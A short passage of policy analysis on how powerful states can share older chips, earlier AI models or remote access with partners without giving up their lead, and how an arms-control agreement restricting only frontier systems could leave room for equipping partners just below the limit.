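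A patron can share some AI without giving up its lead. It can offer older chips and last year's models, or let a partner use its best system remotely while keeping the weights at home. These are also the easiest things for a rival to match. Both powers could therefore comply for years with an agreement that restricted only the most advanced systems, while equipping their partners with everything just below the limit.
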